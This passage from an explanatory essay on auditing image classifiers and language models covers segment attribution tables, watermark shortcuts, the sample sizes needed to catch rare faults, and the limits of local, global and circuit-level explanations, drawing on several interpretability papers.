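and then averages these values over all photographs that contain a segment with the same name. The result is a Segment Attribution Table, which has one row for a watermark wherever it appears.

Averaging can hide a feature. If half of a segment's pixels have an attribution of 3 and the other half −3, the segment's average is zero. A second version of the average counts a segment as zero in every photograph where it is missing. One of the paper's tables instead averages only over photographs that contain the segment, and there watermarks average 0.0135 and manes 0.0051. If watermarks appeared in only a fifth of the photographs and manes in all of them, the second version would give 0.0027 and 0.0051, and the watermark would look less important than the mane.

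Hinns and Martens first applied the method to VGG-16, using 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. For Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest, followed by other parts of the head. That ranking is plausible, but the researchers didn't edit the photographs to confirm it.

Their second experiment used a dataset whose training images nearly always show each action in the same setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving under water. They trained one network on these images and another on a mixture that included other settings. The person was generally more important to the second network, and rock and water were less important. But the person was the most influential segment in only one of the six tables they show, which cover three actions for each network.

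The third experiment is the most informative because the researchers controlled how useful the shortcut was. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once 15% of the zebra training photographs had one. Accuracy on test photographs with and without watermarks stayed similar until the share passed 25%, when the difference was 3.6 percentage points. The difference eventually reached 50 points, because the most affected networks classified every photograph as a zebra if it had a watermark and as a horse if it didn't.

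The tables therefore revealed the problem earlier than accuracy did. But the researchers had chosen the twelve segment names, replacing "neck" with "watermark" for this experiment. The experiment shows that the method can measure reliance on a suspected feature, but not that it would find an unsuspected one. The segmentation network can choose its own segments, but it may not assign one to a blurred background or an unusual exposure.

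Another problem is that a conspicuous watermark attracts attribution even in networks that cannot use it to tell the classes apart, as Clark and colleagues found. In the zebra experiment, the watermark's rank rose as it became more useful, so learning clearly affected the tables. An auditor with only one network cannot compare ranks across networks in this way. Hinns and Martens recommend comparing segments within a table, but a watermark could outrank the mane just because it stands out.

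### How many heatmaps are enough

Neither method can summarize a fault that is missing from the sample. If a fault affects a share *p* of images, the chance that a random sample of *n* images contains no example of it is $(1 - p)^n$. A fault like the copyright tag, which appears in a fifth of images, has a $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%, chance of being missing from a sample of 20. A fault that appears in one image per thousand has about a 74% chance of being missing from a sample of 300.

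These figures assume that a heatmap always reveals the fault when it is present. If heatmaps reveal it only half the time, the chance of seeing no sign of the fault is $(1 - p/2)^n$.

| Share of images with the fault | Heatmaps inspected | No sign, if maps always reveal it | No sign, if maps reveal it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 1% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 74% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5% | 22% |

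Rare faults can still matter. A hospital that processes 100,000 scans a year would encounter a one-in-a-thousand fault about 100 times.

Clustering makes it practical to compute thousands of maps, but a group needs several similar maps to form. Among 5,000 maps, a one-in-a-thousand fault would appear in about five. SpRAy would link each map to about eight others (the natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.5), so these five could not form a separate group even if they were identical.

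The calculation also doesn't cover inputs unlike the sample. If a new scanner adds a mark that no earlier image had, the old sample contains no faulty cases, so inspecting more of it won't reveal the fault.

### How far each explanation reaches

A sample of explanations would tell an auditor more if each one also held for many other images. The auditor could then check the explanations against one another and learn how the classifier behaves between the sampled images. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies when this is possible. It defines a local explanation as a simple rule together with the region around the input where the rule should match the classifier. For example, a gradient implies a linear rule in a small ball around the image.

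Their auditor receives randomly drawn inputs with the classifier's answers and explanations, and has to estimate how often the explanations' rules fail in the regions they cover. They prove that the auditor can need roughly $1/\lambda$ inputs if the smallest region contains a share $\lambda$ of the data. With fewer inputs, hardly any region contains a second one on which to test its rule.

The region that a local explanation covers can be tiny when the data have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three nested spheres and the classifier separates the middle one from the other two. On the outer sphere, a linear rule either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or covers a region containing at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one input in a billion.

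This is an artificial example, and the framework doesn't cover Shapley values. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the same problem with photographs, because the linear rule behind a heatmap of one photograph would hardly work on another. They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs can test each rule by making small changes to its image. This would show whether each explanation is accurate, but wouldn't make it apply to the next patient's scan.

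### Whether global explanations are harder to compute

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, proved that whether a global explanation is harder to obtain than a local one depends on the model and the kind of explanation. They studied explanations with exact guarantees rather than heatmaps. A *local sufficient reason* is a set of features whose values determine the model's answer for one input, whatever values the other features take. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of features that does this for every input.

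Suppose a model has three yes-or-no features and answers yes when the first two are both present and no otherwise. If the first is absent, the answer is no regardless of the other two, so {1} is a local sufficient reason for that input. The smallest global sufficient reason is {1, 2}, because neither feature alone determines the answer for every input and the third never affects it.

The table shows which version of each problem is harder, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty. "Harder" refers to how worst-case difficulty grows with problem size.

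| Problem | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is sufficient | Global | Same | Same |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | Global | Local | Local |
| Decide whether a feature is redundant | Same | Local | Local |
| Decide whether a feature is necessary | Same | Same | Global |
| Count how often fixing a set preserves the answer | Same | Same | Same |

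The results for linear classifiers may be surprising, since their weights are the same for every input. The difficulty comes from the threshold that turns a score into a decision. Suppose the score is $5x_1 + 5x_2 + x_3$, where each feature is 0 or 1. The third feature never changes the answer if the model answers yes at 5 or more, but it can if the threshold is 6, because the first and third features together reach 6 and the first alone doesn't. With many weights, checking whether a small one can change the decision means searching for a combination of the others that comes close enough to the threshold. This is a version of subset sum, a well-known hard problem.

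For trees and networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is easier globally than locally because there is only one minimal global set. If two sets are each sufficient for every input, the features they share are sufficient too. Changing the features outside the first set leaves the answer the same, and then changing the features outside the second set leaves it the same again. Together, these changes can alter every feature that the sets don't share. The argument fails when the sets are sufficient only for a single input, because the first change produces a different input, for which the second set may not be sufficient. One input can therefore have an enormous number of minimal local sets to search through.

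Although this is easier, even checking one set of features is hard in the worst case for a ReLU network. The global explanation also contains less than its name suggests, because it lists the features that can matter without giving the rule that combines them. For example, models that require both of two features, at least one of them, or exactly one of them all have the same global sufficient reason, {1, 2}. For a classifier of photographs, nearly every pixel may matter in at least one picture, in which case the list would include almost the whole image.

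*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the guarantee so that a set of fixed features only has to preserve the answer with a chosen probability. For a global explanation, this probability is averaged over the data. Fixing another feature can never lower the global average, but it can lower the probability for one input. For example, suppose a model of two yes-or-no features answers no only when the first is present and the second absent, and all four inputs are equally likely. When both features are present, the model answers yes, and with nothing fixed, a random input gets the same answer three times in four. Fixing the first feature as present lowers this to one in two. But fixing the first feature at its value in each input raises the average over all inputs from 0.625 to 0.75.

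Because the global average behaves so regularly, a simple procedure can find a minimal global set of features. It starts with all the features and removes them one at a time for as long as the average stays above the chosen level. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset and any model that runs in a reasonable time, this procedure takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Finding a minimal local set for a neural network remains hard in the worst case. But for a photograph with 150,528 numbers, the global procedure could need about 11 billion evaluations of the average. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset, so, like a sample of heatmaps, it doesn't cover other inputs.

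*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) defines a global explanation as an aggregate of local Shapley values over the data. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, both the local values and their aggregate can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and some other models. But efficient computation doesn't make the aggregate a description of how the model works.

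### Whether circuits recur on other prompts

Aggregation is also a problem when researchers study a network's components. They often find a circuit by scoring every connection in a language model on many prompts, averaging the scores and keeping the highest-scoring connections. The resulting circuit is a summary of local explanations. If the model uses different connections for different prompts, the circuit may not describe well how it handles any of them, just as the average ship heatmap showed only a blob in the middle of the frame.

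One of the best-known circuits is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers explained this as a three-step algorithm that finds the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the explanation by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again. Both names now appeared twice, so the algorithm should have failed, but the model still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time.

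They then ran the circuit by itself. The table shows how much higher the log probability of the right name was than that of the wrong one, for the full model and the circuit each. Faithfulness is the circuit's figure divided by the model's, so the ideal is 1.

| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
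| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model because the researchers isolated it by replacing the signals on all other connections with averages. As a result, the components that detect repeated names received information only from the second "John", the name the model should avoid. The test effectively supplied the answer, and no one had noticed because the original prompts repeated only one name.

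When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for the longer prompts, they found all the original components again, along with some extra connections. The connections overlapped by 92% for two mentions and 85% for three. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. Its components do, but the algorithm that was supposed to explain them predicted the wrong result on the new prompts, which matters more for validation.

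Other changes of wording seem to alter even the parts of the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separately identified a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small matched singular and plural verbs to their subjects. They measured the similarity of two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between circuits from different groups. They also found differences between templates in two other tasks, including the one with John and Mary, and in a second language model.

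Several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and a search may pick any of them. This could explain some of the difference, but random choices wouldn't produce two such clear groups. Nainani and colleagues found an overlap of 85% to 92%. The contrast may come from their prompts, which only added sentences to a familiar one, or from different methods of finding circuits.

Wu and colleagues also examined how much circuits change when only the sample of prompts changes. The leading method scores connections with a form of Integrated Gradients, which gives equal weight to the gradient at every step from one prompt to another. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how much the connection's activation changes in that step. If an activation stays at 0 in the first step and rises to 1 in the second, and the gradients are 4 and 1, the leading method gives 2.5 and the new one gives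 1. The new method produced circuits at least as consistent between samples as the leading method did. But better scoring can't make different circuits the same, and Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in countless ways.

### From a summary to a mechanism

Suppose heatmaps mark the copyright tag in 60 of 300 randomly chosen horse photographs, and removing the tag changes the classifier's answer in all 60. An auditor can then report that the classifier depends on the tag in at least about 20% of photographs from that source, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 25%. Aggregation can support this kind of summary of what the model relied on across the inputs sampled. If the auditor had not tested the effect of removing the tag, the 20% would only measure how often the heatmaps mark it.

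A claim about the mechanism must also hold for new kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to test this. The researchers trained small language models to close nested brackets correctly, then simplified the internal vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model uses. Each simplified model still produced answers, so they could compare it directly with the original.

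A simplified model that kept only four dimensions of these vectors gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Another simplification, which made the model use only the highest-scoring bracket, matched the original until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. An auditor who trusted these simplified models would have underestimated the original's accuracy on new arrangements and overestimated it on deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

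An auditor could test an account of an X-ray classifier in the same way. The auditor would settle on an account specific enough to produce an answer for any scan before seeing data from a new hospital, then count how often its answers matched the classifier's there, especially on scans the classifier got wrong. The auditor would still have to compare the account with rival ones and test it by changing the classifier's components. An account that failed could still be useful if people relied on it only where it held. The three-step algorithm for names, for example, may still be right for prompts in which only one name is repeated.
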